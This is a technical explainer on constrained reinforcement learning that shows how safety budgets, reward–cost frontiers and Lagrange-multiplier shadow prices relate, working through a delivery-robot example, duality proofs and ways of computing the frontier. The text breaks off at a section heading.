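# Reporting Shadow Prices and Reward–Cost Frontiers When Choosing a Safety Budget

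## Safety budgets, trade-off curves and shadow prices

A safety budget caps the average harm or rule-breaking that a learned system may cause while it does its task. A company that runs delivery robots might accept two collisions per thousand trips, but not ten. Tighter budgets usually reduce performance, because a robot that must hit fewer things drives more slowly and takes longer routes. The reward–cost frontier is the curve of the best performance achievable at each budget. The slope of that curve at a chosen budget is the shadow price, a term from economics for the rate at which performance falls as the budget tightens.

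Both ideas belong to optimisation theory in general. In machine learning they come up mostly in reinforcement learning, which supplies the definitions below.

### Reinforcement learning under a constraint

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent observes the current state (for a delivery robot, its position, its speed and what its sensors detect nearby), takes an action, and receives a number called the reward. The action changes the state, and the loop repeats until the episode ends, which for the robot is the end of a trip. A policy, written $\pi$, assigns a probability to each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

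A designer who cares about collisions could subtract a penalty for each one from the reward, but the right penalty is hard to choose. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei pointed out that nobody can check before training which penalty corresponds to which level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. They argued for keeping safety out of the reward and imposing it as a separate constraint. The accompanying announcement, OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), illustrates the difference with a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the developer sets the fine at the start and accepts the collision rate that results. With a constraint, the developer sets an acceptable collision rate, and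 the training procedure adjusts the fine until the car meets it.

The standard formalism for this is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, which most papers trace to Eitan Altman's 1999 book of that name. A CMDP has a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward $r$, a separate cost signal $c$ that counts unsafe events, and a budget $d$. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.) Every policy then has two scores, its return and its constraint cost:

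$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big], \qquad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big].$$

The task is to find the policy with the highest $J_R(\pi)$ among those with $J_C(\pi) \le d$. Many papers call $d$ the "cost limit" or "threshold"; *SGPC* (2026), which proposes a training method for such problems, uses both names. A CMDP can also have several cost signals, each with its own budget, though Ray and colleagues combined all of theirs into one.

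Because $J_C$ is an expectation, the budget limits the average cost over episodes, and single episodes can exceed it. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy with no cost in 90 out of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, which is within a budget of 25.

A safety budget has to be on the same scale as the cost it limits, as *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) notes. Many algorithms discount the future, multiplying the reward and cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma$ slightly below 1, but benchmarks often state the budget as a plain sum over the episode. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a policy that spreads a cost of 25 evenly over 1,000 steps has a discounted cost of only about 2.5. A developer who applied a budget of 25 to the discounted sum would therefore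 allow roughly ten times as many unsafe steps as intended.

### Where budgets come from

The formalism does not fix the value of $d$. Ray and colleagues call it "a human-selected hyperparameter", and they released Safety Gym, their set of simulated robot tasks, with cost functions but no thresholds because they thought the human designer should choose the threshold. In their own experiments they used 25 in every environment and gave no reason for it. Each step with an unsafe interaction had a cost of 1, all other steps had a cost of 0, and episodes lasted 1,000 steps, so a threshold of 25 corresponds to unsafe interactions on 2.5% of steps.

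The budget of 25 has remained in use. It appears in the example code of SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for a library of safe-learning algorithms. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) applies it to ten tasks, and Tetteh and Fleming apply it to all of theirs. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) presents a new and much faster benchmark with eight tasks of its own, where a policy also counts as safe when its cost stays below 25. But the cost measures different things in different tasks. In some of them, 25 means 25 steps inside a hazard zone, and in others it means 25 steps above a speed limit. In one *CRAX* task, the cost grows with how far the agent rises above a permitted height, so 25 is not a count at all. The same number is therefore unlikely to be the right budget for all of these tasks.

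Papers occasionally depart from the default budget. *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a budget of 40 for PointGoal1 and CarGoal1, two navigation tasks that Ray and colleagues ran at 25.

Ray and colleagues' results suggest that the same limit can reduce return by very different amounts on different tasks. They compared PPO, a widely used training algorithm that ignored the costs, with a version that enforced the limit of 25. The constrained version earned about 35% of the unconstrained return on the nine tasks with a moderate number of hazards, and about 13% on the nine with dense hazards. These gaps overstate the effect of the limit itself, because some of the shortfall comes from poor learning. With the constraint on, the benchmark's four-legged robot earned essentially nothing on any of its tasks, which the researchers attributed to algorithms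 that struggle to learn safe walking. But even a perfect algorithm run at $d = 25$ would not show whether a limit of 30 would have recovered most of the loss or almost none of it, which would be more useful to know.

A shared, arbitrary limit is defensible for comparing algorithms, since everyone has to run at the same one. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) doubt that it is adequate even for this purpose. They say practitioners often set the limit to "an arbitrary value" without considering how restrictive it is for the task. They measured slopes that vary between tasks and between limits within a task, and they ask benchmark designers to publish frontiers along with the tasks.

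A sensible limit is hard to choose in advance. Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2024), in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, say this is because the trade-off between reward and constraints is undefined when the designer has to specify the constraints. *Resilient Constrained Learning*, which addresses the same problem in machine learning more broadly, adds that often the only way to find out how a requirement affects performance is to solve the learning problem with the requirement in place.

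### The frontier, the Lagrangian and the price

The frontier is the function that gives the best achievable return at each budget:

$$V(d) = \max_{\pi\,:\,J_C(\pi)\le d} J_R(\pi).$$

It can never fall as $d$ grows, because any policy that fits within a tight budget also fits within a looser one.

Suppose a developer has trained three policies for a delivery robot. The constraint cost is measured in collisions per 1,000 trips and the return in reward points per trip.

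| Policy | Collisions per 1,000 trips | Reward points per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0 | 10 |
| Moderate | 2 | 16 |
| Fast | 10 | 20 |

Three policies give three points, and a curve needs the budgets in between. The developer can reach those by mixing: before each trip the robot draws one of the policies at random and follows it to the end. If it draws the moderate policy with probability $p$ and the cautious one otherwise, its average cost is $2p$ and its average return is $10 + 6p$, which puts it on the straight line between the two points. Mixing moderate and fast fills in the line between those two in the same way. Mixing cautious and fast directly is a waste. At 6 collisions that mixture earns 16 points, while an even mixture of moderate and fast earns 18. So the frontier is

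$$V(d) = \begin{cases} 10 + 3d & 0 \le d \le 2\\ 16 + 0.5\,(d-2) & 2 \le d \le 10\\ 20 & d \ge 10.\end{cases}$$

With three policies, anyone can find the best mixture by hand. With a neural network and millions of possible policies, most developers go through the Lagrangian, which folds the constraint into the objective:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big).$$

The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ is the weight on constraint cost, equivalent to the collision fine in OpenAI's example. With a budget of 6 and $\lambda = 1$, the cautious policy scores $10 + 6 = 16$, the moderate one $16 + 4 = 20$ and the fast one $20 - 4 = 16$, so an algorithm maximising $L$ would choose the moderate policy. The algorithm usually adjusts $\lambda$ during training. In the SafePO code, an average episode cost of 50 against a limit of 25 raises $\lambda$, and the next policy update then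 gives more weight to avoiding cost.

The shadow price at a budget $d$ is the return lost per unit of budget removed:

$$\lim_{h \downarrow 0} \frac{V(d) - V(d-h)}{h}.$$

Where the frontier is smooth, the shadow price is its derivative $V'(d)$. If the frontier is also concave, the shadow price equals the value of $\lambda$ that solves the constrained problem, which is why much of the literature uses "multiplier" and "shadow price" interchangeably. *Duality in Optimization* (2026), a tutorial, explains the name "shadow price" by noting that the multiplier at the solution measures how far the objective could shift if someone loosened the constraint a little. The idea also applies to budgets unrelated to safety. *CLAUSE* (2025) describes a question-answering system with separate limits on graph edges, reasoning steps and tokens of text, and treats the three multipliers as predictions of how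 much accuracy a little more of each resource would add.

The robot's shadow price is 3 at $d = 1$ and 0.5 at $d = 6$. It is zero above 10 collisions, because the fast policy already does as well as any policy can and extra budget goes unused. At exactly $d = 2$ the frontier has a kink, where its slope changes abruptly, so the price depends on whether the budget is tightened or relaxed. Tightening it loses 3 points per unit, while relaxing it gains only 0.5.

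A price has units of reward per unit of cost, and without them the number is nearly useless because it depends on how the designer scaled the reward. Here, the price of 0.5 at $d = 6$ means half a point per trip for each collision per thousand trips. Over a thousand trips, the robot gives up 500 points for each collision avoided. At $d = 1$, it gives up 3,000. Tetteh and Fleming, for one of their algorithms, fixed the multiplier at roughly 0.06 to 0.15 in navigation tasks and at 20 to 30 in running tasks. They attribute the gap entirely to the size of the rewards, which are in the tens for navigation and in the thousands for running. The gap therefore doesn't mean that a running robot has to give up hundreds of times more performance to be safe.

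### Reporting the curve before fixing the budget

The proposal reverses the usual order of work. Before anyone sets the limit, developers estimate $V(d)$ over a range of budgets and show the curve, with the shadow price marked along it, to whoever has the authority to decide.

Suppose instead that the manager of the robot fleet hears only that "the limit is 6". Engineers can work to that limit, but it gives the manager almost no basis for judging whether 6 is a good choice. The manager doesn't learn that the robot earns 18 points a trip at this setting, or that lowering the limit to 2 would remove two thirds of the collisions and reduce the return by 2 points, about 11%. Nor does the manager learn that going from 2 collisions to none would reduce the return by another 6 points, three times the loss for half as many collisions prevented. A manager who thinks a typical collision does more than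 500 points' worth of damage has a good reason to tighten the limit, but can't tell that from the limit alone.

If the engineers had announced a limit of 1, the missing information would have supported a looser limit. Each collision avoided at that budget sacrifices 3,000 points, which some managers would consider too much. Reporting the shadow price therefore doesn't inherently favour safety or performance.

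One can reasonably argue for leaving out the shadow price. OpenAI argued for constraints because they let people choose outcomes and leave the trade-offs to the algorithm. A manager or regulator can form a view about a collision rate, unlike a penalty in reward points. Ray and colleagues add that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, beyond which reducing the cost further doesn't make the system meaningfully safer. If such a point exists and people know where it is, the budget should be set there whatever the slope of the frontier, and the shadow price only records the reward lost by complying.

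Whether there is a point below which reducing a cost further brings no safety benefit depends on the cost signal. A force limit on a robot arm may well have such a point, below which contact does no injury. A collision count has no obvious one above zero, because the third collision in a thousand trips is about as bad as the second. Someone still has to decide how many collisions to accept, and in doing so they also choose a return, whether or not anyone has shown it to them.

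Another way to handle this difficulty is to automate the choice. Ding and colleagues' algorithm searches for the policy and the constraint levels together, relaxing constraints as it trains, and *Resilient Constrained Learning* also adapts the requirements during learning. The developer then does not have to guess a limit, but the rule for relaxing it contains a judgement about how much safety to give up for a given gain in performance. Reporting the frontier leaves that judgement to the fleet manager, but it requires training enough policies to draw the curve.

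## Why the Lagrange multiplier is the slope of the frontier

A training run that enforces a budget produces a value of $\lambda$ as well as a policy. If that $\lambda$ equals the slope of the frontier, the developer gets a shadow price from every run, without training a second policy at a nearby budget to measure it. The equality depends on the frontier being concave, and its concavity isn't obvious because return and constraint cost are both complicated functions of the policy.

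### Describing a policy by its visits

Suppose the delivery robot comes to a junction where it can stay on the main road or turn into an alley, and in the alley it can drive fast or slowly. It earns 4 points for driving fast in the alley and nothing otherwise. One policy always turns in and drives fast, so it earns 4. Another never turns in, and would drive slowly if it did, so it earns 0. If a developer averages the two policies' action probabilities, the new policy turns in on half of its trips and drives fast on half of those. It earns an average of 1 point per trip, which is less than 2, the average of the two original returns. The return is 4 times the probability of turning in multiplied by the probability of driving fast in the alley. Longer tasks involve products of many probabilities, so maximising return is not a convex problem in the policy.

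The standard remedy is to describe a policy by the visits it produces. The occupation measure of a policy $\pi$ records how often the agent is in each state $s$ and takes each action $a$ there:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the entries add up to 1. Singh, Gupta and Shroff (2020), in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints*, use a version without discounting, which is simply the long-run fraction of time spent on each state–action pair. Either way, the two scores of a policy become weighted sums of its visits. In the discounted case,

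$$J_R(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a), \qquad J_C(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a).$$

The rewards and costs are fixed weights, so return and constraint cost are both linear in $\rho$.

Not every table of frequencies is possible, since a robot can't be in the alley more often than it turns into it. The possible tables are those with no negative entries that satisfy a flow equation at every state:

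$$\sum_a \rho(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,p_0(s) + \gamma\sum_{s',a'}\rho(s',a')\,P(s\mid s',a').$$

Here $p_0$ is the distribution of starting states and $P$ gives the transition probabilities. Visits to a state must equal the starts there plus the transitions into it, with discounting. These conditions are linear, so if two tables satisfy them, any weighted average of them does too. The set of occupation measures is therefore convex.

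Each table in the set also belongs to a real policy. Singh and colleagues recover that policy by division. In state $s$, it takes action $a$ with probability $\rho(s,a)/\sum_{a'}\rho(s,a')$, and in a state with no visits it can follow any rule. For the robot at the junction, the average of the two tables gives a policy that turns into the alley on half of its trips and always drives fast there, because the policy with the slow setting never enters the alley. The new policy earns 2 points, the average of the two returns.

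### The frontier is concave

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) bases its proof on this fact. The paper states constraints as minimum levels of reward, but the steps are the same for a cost budget.

Take two budgets $d_1$ and $d_2$, with best policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ and occupation measures $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$. For any weight $w$ between 0 and 1, the average $w\rho_1 + (1-w)\rho_2$ is also an occupation measure, so some policy $\pi_w$ produces it. By linearity,

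$$J_C(\pi_w) = wJ_C(\pi_1) + (1-w)J_C(\pi_2) \le wd_1 + (1-w)d_2,$$
$$J_R(\pi_w) = wV(d_1) + (1-w)V(d_2).$$

So $\pi_w$ fits within the averaged budget, and the best policy at that budget does at least as well:

$$V\big(wd_1 + (1-w)d_2\big) \ge wV(d_1) + (1-w)V(d_2).$$

If no policy can meet one of the two budgets, $V$ is $-\infty$ at that budget and the inequality holds trivially. The inequality is the definition of a concave function, which means that a straight line between two points on the curve never passes above it. In the robot example, the line from 0 to 10 collisions reaches 15 points at its midpoint, while $V(5)$ is 17.5.

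Mixing gives the same result more directly, but the occupation measure shows that a single policy that randomises over actions during the trip can do just as well as a random draw before each trip.

Ding and colleagues prove for several constraints at once (Lemma 1) that the optimal return is concave in the constraint levels and never rises when a constraint tightens. *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition* (2026) studies how to choose which measurements to pay for before making a prediction. It takes the same two properties, for tasks of fixed length, from Altman's book.

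Concavity also means that the slope, or shadow price, never rises as the budget grows. For the robot, it falls from 3 to 0.5 to 0. As the budget tightens, avoiding each further collision therefore reduces reward by at least as much as avoiding the one before.

### Finding the multiplier

The next step connects this curve to $\lambda$. Write $D(\lambda)$ for the highest value of the Lagrangian that any policy reaches at a given $\lambda$:

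$$D(\lambda) = \max_\pi\,\big[J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big].$$

For every $\lambda \ge 0$, $D(\lambda)$ is at least $V(d)$, because the best policy within the budget has $J_C \le d$ and the term with $\lambda$ therefore adds a nonnegative amount to its return. Each $\lambda$ thus gives an upper bound on the frontier at $d$, and the optimal multiplier gives the lowest such bound. The difference between that lowest bound and $V(d)$ is the duality gap.

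At a budget of 6, the robot's three policies give

$$D(\lambda) = \max\{10+6\lambda,\; 16+4\lambda,\; 20-4\lambda\}.$$

This equals 20 at $\lambda = 0$ and at $\lambda = 1$. Its minimum is 18, at $\lambda = 0.5$, and $V(6)$ is also 18, so there is no gap. Paternain and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that the gap is zero for constrained reinforcement learning in general, under conditions described below. Their proof combines concavity with a standard theorem of convex analysis. Boyd and Vandenberghe explain the geometry in *Convex Optimization*. At any point on a concave curve, except possibly at its ends, one can draw a straight line that touches the curve there and lies on or above it everywhere else. The slope of that line is $\lambda$.

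For the robot, the line runs along the segment between the moderate and fast policies, with slope $(20-16)/(10-2) = 0.5$. At that $\lambda$, the Lagrangian is 18 for both policies. An algorithm that maximises $L$ with the right multiplier could therefore return the moderate policy, which leaves some of the budget unused, or the fast one, which exceeds it. The developer still has to mix them to get 6 collisions and 18 points.

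### What the price implies for larger changes

Suppose $\lambda$ is an optimal multiplier at budget $d$, and let $\pi'$ be the best policy at some other budget $d'$. With no gap, $V(d)$ is the maximum of the Lagrangian over all policies, including $\pi'$, so

$$V(d) \ge J_R(\pi') - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi') - d) \ge V(d') - \lambda\,(d' - d).$$

The last step uses $J_C(\pi') \le d'$. Rearranging gives

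$$V(d') \le V(d) + \lambda\,(d' - d).$$

The inequality holds for every $d'$, even those far from $d$. Tightening the budget therefore lowers the return by at least $\lambda$ times the cut in budget, and loosening it raises the return by at most $\lambda$ times the increase in budget. The table compares these bounds with the true changes in return for a robot that starts at a budget of 6, with $\lambda = 0.5$ and a return of 18.

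| New budget | Change in return implied by $\lambda$ | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | −8 |
| 2 | −2 | −2 |
| 10 | +2 | +2 |
| 14 | +4 | +2 |

The price is exact as long as the budget stays on the same straight segment. Beyond that segment, it understates the loss from tightening to 0 and overstates the gain from relaxing to 14. At a budget of 1, for example, the price of 3 implies that relaxing to 10 collisions would gain 27 points, but the actual gain is 7.

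As Boyd and Vandenberghe describe the asymmetry, tightening the constraint does a lot of harm if $\lambda$ is large, and loosening it does little good if $\lambda$ is small. But a large $\lambda$ is no evidence that a much looser budget would do much good, and a small $\lambda$ is no evidence that a much tighter one would do little harm. A manager who wants to go from 6 collisions to none needs the curve, because extrapolating from the shadow price at 6 accounts for less than half of the loss.

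For small changes, the inequality pins $\lambda$ down. Setting $d' = d - h$ and then $d' = d + h$, for a small positive $h$, gives

$$\frac{V(d+h)-V(d)}{h} \;\le\; \lambda \;\le\; \frac{V(d)-V(d-h)}{h}.$$

As $h$ shrinks, the left side approaches the gain per unit from relaxing the budget, and the right side approaches the loss per unit from tightening it. Where the frontier is smooth, these two rates are equal, so $\lambda$ must equal the derivative $V'(d)$.

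The converse also holds. Suppose some $\lambda \ge 0$ satisfies the inequality for every $d'$. Any policy $\pi$ returns at most $V(J_C(\pi))$, which is at most $V(d) + \lambda(J_C(\pi) - d)$. No policy can then score above $V(d)$ in the Lagrangian, so $\lambda$ closes the duality gap and is an optimal multiplier. Lemma 2 of Ding and colleagues states this equivalence in terms of subgradients, the slopes of lines that touch a curve without crossing it. Their formulas have the opposite sign because their variable measures how far a constraint tightens. Their method of relaxing constraints relies on this equivalence.

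### Kinks have two prices

At a kink, the two sides of the inequality stay apart, and every number between them is a valid multiplier. For the robot at $d = 2$,

$$D(\lambda) = \max\{10+2\lambda,\; 16,\; 20-8\lambda\},$$

which equals 16 for every $\lambda$ from 0.5, the price of relaxing the budget, to 3, the price of tightening it. A solver that returns one number from this range has solved the problem correctly, but the number may be wrong by a factor of six for the change the manager has in mind.

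A single shadow price is least informative at a kink, which is where a well-informed manager is likely to set the budget. A budget picked at random would almost never land exactly on a kink, but people who have seen the frontier don't pick budgets at random. In the robot example, 2 collisions is the natural place to stop, because going below 2 sacrifices much more reward for each collision avoided.

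The value of $\lambda$ at the end of training depends on the algorithm. The training procedure of Paternain and colleagues, adapted to a cost budget, starts with $\lambda = 0$ and raises it in proportion to how far the cost exceeds the budget. At a budget of 2, the robot's best response to a low $\lambda$ is the fast policy, which causes 10 collisions, so $\lambda$ rises. Once $\lambda$ passes 0.5, the best response is the moderate policy, which causes exactly 2 collisions, so $\lambda$ stops changing. If the run had started from $\lambda = 5$, the best response would have been the cautious policy, and $\lambda$ would have fallen to just under 3, where the moderate policy becomes the best response. The same task, budget and final policy can therefore have a reported shadow price of about 0.5 or about 3, depending on where $\lambda$ started.

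Solvers for linear programs, which can handle a constrained problem directly when it is small and the transition probabilities are known, have a similar weakness. MOSEK's *Sensitivity Analysis*, a manual page for a commercial solver, warns that its method can mislead because the answer depends on which of several optimal solutions the solver finds. In the manual's example, three plants supply four stores, and the first plant's capacity of 400 has a shadow price of 3, listed for both increases and decreases. Only the accompanying range, from −300 to 0, shows that the price applies to decreases alone. Working through the example by hand shows that one more unit of capacity saves only 1, because it frees another plant to take over a delivery to the fourth store at a cost that is 1 lower. Losing a unit moves a delivery to the third store onto a route that costs 3 more.

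Monteiro and Mehrotra (1996), in *A general parametric analysis approach and its implication to sensitivity analysis*, explain how to compute both prices. The one-sided slopes of a linear program's value are the smallest and largest prices among all its optimal multipliers, and computing each takes one more linear program. For a maximisation problem such as the robot's, the largest is the price of tightening and the smallest is the price of relaxing. They also show that one type of solution, which some interior-point solvers produce, always gives a price strictly between the two slopes at a kink. For the robot at $d = 2$, that price might be 1.7, which is wrong for both tightening and relaxing.

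This confusion has a long history in business planning. *Sensitivity analysis in linear programming* (1997) describes the problems that standard software can cause and tests more complete methods on a large model of an oil refinery. *The difference between the managerial and mathematical interpretation of sensitivity analysis results* (2000) finds that the usual output does not satisfactorily answer managers' questions when a model has this kind of degeneracy. For a safety budget, a report should give separate, labeled shadow prices for tightening and relaxing the budget. The shadow price defined in the previous section is the one for tightening, so at a kink it is the largest valid multiplier.

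### Budgets that don't bind

The Lagrangian also shows why the shadow price is zero when some of the budget is unused. Suppose the best policy $\pi^*$ has $J_C(\pi^*) < d$ and $\lambda$ is positive. Then the Lagrangian at $\pi^*$ would exceed $V(d)$ by $\lambda(d - J_C(\pi^*))$. But $V(d)$ is the Lagrangian's maximum over policies, so $\lambda$ must be zero. Textbooks call this complementary slackness. The lecture notes for Stanford's optimisation course CME 307 call slack constraints "uninteresting" because removing them changes nothing.

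With a budget of 15, the robot still has only 10 collisions, so the shadow price is zero. A safety manager can therefore lower the limit to 10 without losing any return, which is worth doing if a later version of the robot might otherwise collide more often. Lowering the limit to 2, however, would reduce the return by 4 points.

The multiplier can also be zero when the budget binds. At exactly 10 collisions, the robot's frontier has another kink, where tightening the budget lowers reward by 0.5 per collision and relaxing it gains nothing. Every $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.5 is valid there, so a solver could return 0 even though avoiding one more collision would lower reward.

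### Several budgets

With several cost signals, $V$ depends on a list of budgets $d_1, \dots, d_m$, and each has its own multiplier. The inequality becomes

$$V(d') \le V(d) + \sum_{i=1}^m \lambda_i\,(d'_i - d_i).$$

*CLAUSE* writes each of its three prices as a partial derivative of the best achievable accuracy, so each price measures how that accuracy changes with one budget while the others stay fixed. The prices have different units, so they can't be ranked until someone decides how many tokens a reasoning step is worth.

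The partial derivatives exist only away from kinks, and overlapping constraints easily create kinks. Suppose that every collision leads to one damage claim and that the manager limits both to 6 per thousand trips. Relaxing either limit alone gains nothing, because the other still binds. Tightening either alone loses 0.5 points per unit. Any two non-negative multipliers that add up to 0.5 are valid, including 0.5 for collisions and 0 for claims. A manager who saw that pair would wrongly conclude that tightening the limit on claims loses nothing. The separate prices for tightening and relaxing each limit, 0.5 and 0, avoid this mistake. To price a change in several limits at once, one has to move them together, which Monteiro and Mehrotra's method allows.

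### Conditions

Theorem 1 of Paternain and colleagues requires bounded rewards and a strictly feasible policy, meaning one that meets every constraint with room to spare. Bounded rewards keep the returns finite and let the proof turn an infinite sum over time into visit frequencies. Strict feasibility, also called Slater's condition, is what stops the price from growing without limit. If some policy $\bar\pi$ has a cost of $d - \eta$, with $\eta > 0$, the inequality for tightening gives

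$$\lambda \le \frac{V(d) - J_R(\bar\pi)}{\eta}.$$

For the robot at $d = 2$, the cautious policy has 2 fewer collisions than the budget allows and earns 6 points less than the optimum, so $\lambda$ can be at most $6/2 = 3$. This bound equals the reward lost per collision when the budget is tightened. *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2021) proves a bound of the same kind for long-run averages.

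At $d = 0$ no policy is strictly feasible, since none has fewer than zero collisions. Every $\lambda$ of 3 or more is then valid. The frontier's slope is still 3 in the direction of a looser budget, but it is infinite in the other direction because the budget can't be tightened. The duality gap stays at zero because this small problem is a linear program, and Boyd and Vandenberghe note that linear constraints don't need strict feasibility. With infinitely many states, there may be no valid finite $\lambda$. For example, a frontier shaped like $\sqrt{d}$ has a vertical slope at zero, which no finite $\lambda$ can match. *In-Context Pure Exploration in Continuous Decision Spaces* (2026) uses the same argument to prove a zero gap for a different learning problem, and shows that strict feasibility keeps the chosen budget away from the edge of the feasible range, the only place where a curve of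 this kind can jump.

The developer also has to allow policies that randomise. Otherwise, the robot must follow one of its three policies on every trip, and the frontier becomes a step function. The best it can do at a budget of 6 is then the moderate policy's 16 points. *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition* bounds the loss by the rise of the segment that contains the budget, which is 4 points here. The actual loss is 2 points.

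The theorem covers constraints on expected sums and some others that can be rewritten in that form. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) applies it to constraints that penalise bad outcomes more heavily, by rewriting them as expected sums of modified rewards with certain parameters held fixed. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) shows that strong duality also holds when the objective includes a bonus for randomness (entropy) in the policy, which is a common addition. However, $\lambda$ is then the slope of the modified objective, not the return. A duality gap can appear when the policy must work for a range of possible transition probabilities, according to *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025).

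### Policies made of neural networks

The proof lets the developer choose any policy whatsoever, but a neural network with a fixed number of parameters can't represent every one. Paternain and colleagues handle this by measuring how close the network can get. They call a family of policies $\epsilon$-universal if, for every policy, some setting of the parameters has action probabilities that differ from it by at most $\epsilon$ in total in every state. Let $B_R$ and $B_C$ be the largest possible reward and cost in one step, and let $D_\theta$ be the lowest upper bound that the multipliers give when only the network's policies compete. For a single constraint, their Theorem 2 becomes

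$$V(d) \;\ge\; D_\theta \;\ge\; V(d) - \big(B_R + \lambda_\epsilon B_C\big)\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $\lambda_\epsilon$ is the multiplier at a slightly tighter budget. No return can exceed $B_R/(1-\gamma)$, and the shortfall is at most a fraction $\epsilon\,(1 + \lambda_\epsilon B_C/B_R)$ of that maximum. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\lambda_\epsilon B_C = B_R$, this bound is 2%. The guarantee weakens as $\lambda_\epsilon$ rises, and there is no guarantee if no policy can meet the tighter budget.

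The result concerns what the best parameters could achieve, but training has to find them. For their convergence theorem, Paternain and colleagues assume that the learning algorithm gets within some fixed error $\delta$ of the best Lagrangian value for every $\lambda$. They defend this by citing how well such algorithms perform in practice, but it is a strong assumption because maximising over a network's parameters is still a non-convex problem. It looks doubtful for Ray and colleagues' four-legged robot, which earned almost no reward once the constraint was applied. Paternain and colleagues also concede that most networks in use are not universal in the required sense, since they output only the mean of a distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance. Such a network can't give equal probability to passing an obstacle on the left and on the right without also giving some probability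 to driving into it.

Their experiment shows both kinds of error on a small scale. An agent on a grid has to cross one of two bridges to reach a goal. The shorter route uses an unsafe bridge, which the constraint requires the agent to avoid with 99% probability. When the researchers maximised the Lagrangian exactly at each step, using a shortest-path algorithm, the duality gap effectively vanished. When they instead took a single step of ordinary policy learning, the gap shrank more slowly, and their theory predicts that it settles near zero without reaching it. They also made the policy coarser by forcing groups of neighbouring squares to share action probabilities. The gap grew as the policy became coarser, and with the coarsest grouping the agent failed to learn a successful policy.

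Even a small gap doesn't ensure an accurate shadow price. The convergence theorem bounds the error in $D(\lambda)$, but the error in $\lambda$ can still be large where $D$ is nearly flat. For the robot at a budget of 6, multipliers of 0.4 and 0.6 both give a value of 18.4, which is only about 2% above the true optimum of 18, although each multiplier is off by 20%.

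## Computing the frontier from trained policies

The delivery robot's frontier was easy to draw because its three policies already existed. A developer usually starts with only a simulator and a training algorithm. An ordinary training run yields one policy, which gives one point on or below the frontier. Methods for drawing the whole frontier differ in how many runs they need, which budgets they reach, and whether they give a usable shadow price at each point.

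### Sweeping the multiplier

In a multiplier sweep, the developer chooses a list of values of $\lambda$, trains one policy on the combined reward $r - \lambda c$ for each value, and plots each policy's return against its constraint cost. The budget $d$ doesn't affect training because, for a fixed $\lambda$, the term $\lambda d$ in the Lagrangian is the same for every policy. The developer can therefore use any reinforcement learning algorithm and do all the runs in parallel. In a study of 2,480 runs, Spoor and colleagues used 25 values of $\lambda$ spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale between 0.1 and 10, with ten random seeds.

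For the delivery robot, that grid would produce the fast policy at the nine values below 0.5, the moderate policy at the nine between 0.5 and 3, and the cautious policy at the seven above 3. Twenty-five perfect runs would give three distinct points, and a finer grid would give the same three. The moderate and fast policies tie at exactly $\lambda = 0.5$, but neither has a cost of 6, so the sweep has no point at a budget of 6.

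Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019) got a similar result in *Value constrained model-free continuous control* when they trained a simulated four-legged robot to move forward with a fixed penalty on motor power. With a penalty weight of 0.003, the robot stood still. With 0.001, it reached the end of the course before time ran out, at about 1.25 metres per second and 775 watts, and two smaller weights gave the same speed at higher power. None of the four weights produced a slow walk. Some weight between 0.001 and 0.003 might have, but nobody could have known in advance which one.

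The repeated corners still bound the shadow prices. On the 25-value grid, the fast policy is best at $\lambda = 0.46$ and the moderate policy is best at 0.56, so the shadow price of relaxing a budget of 2 collisions lies between those values. The best policy changes from moderate to cautious between 2.6 and 3.2, so the shadow price of tightening the budget lies in that range.

A developer can also find the frontier with far fewer runs by choosing each $\lambda$ from the results so far. Training at $\lambda = 0$ and at a very large value gives the fast and cautious policies. The line between them has a slope of 1, so the next run uses $\lambda = 1$ and gives the moderate policy, which lies above the line. The lines joining the moderate policy to the other two have slopes of 3 and 0.5. Training at those values produces no policy above either line, so the frontier is complete after five runs.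 When training is noisy, the developer has to judge whether a new point really lies above a line or only appears to because of a lucky seed.

### Feeding the multiplier to the policy

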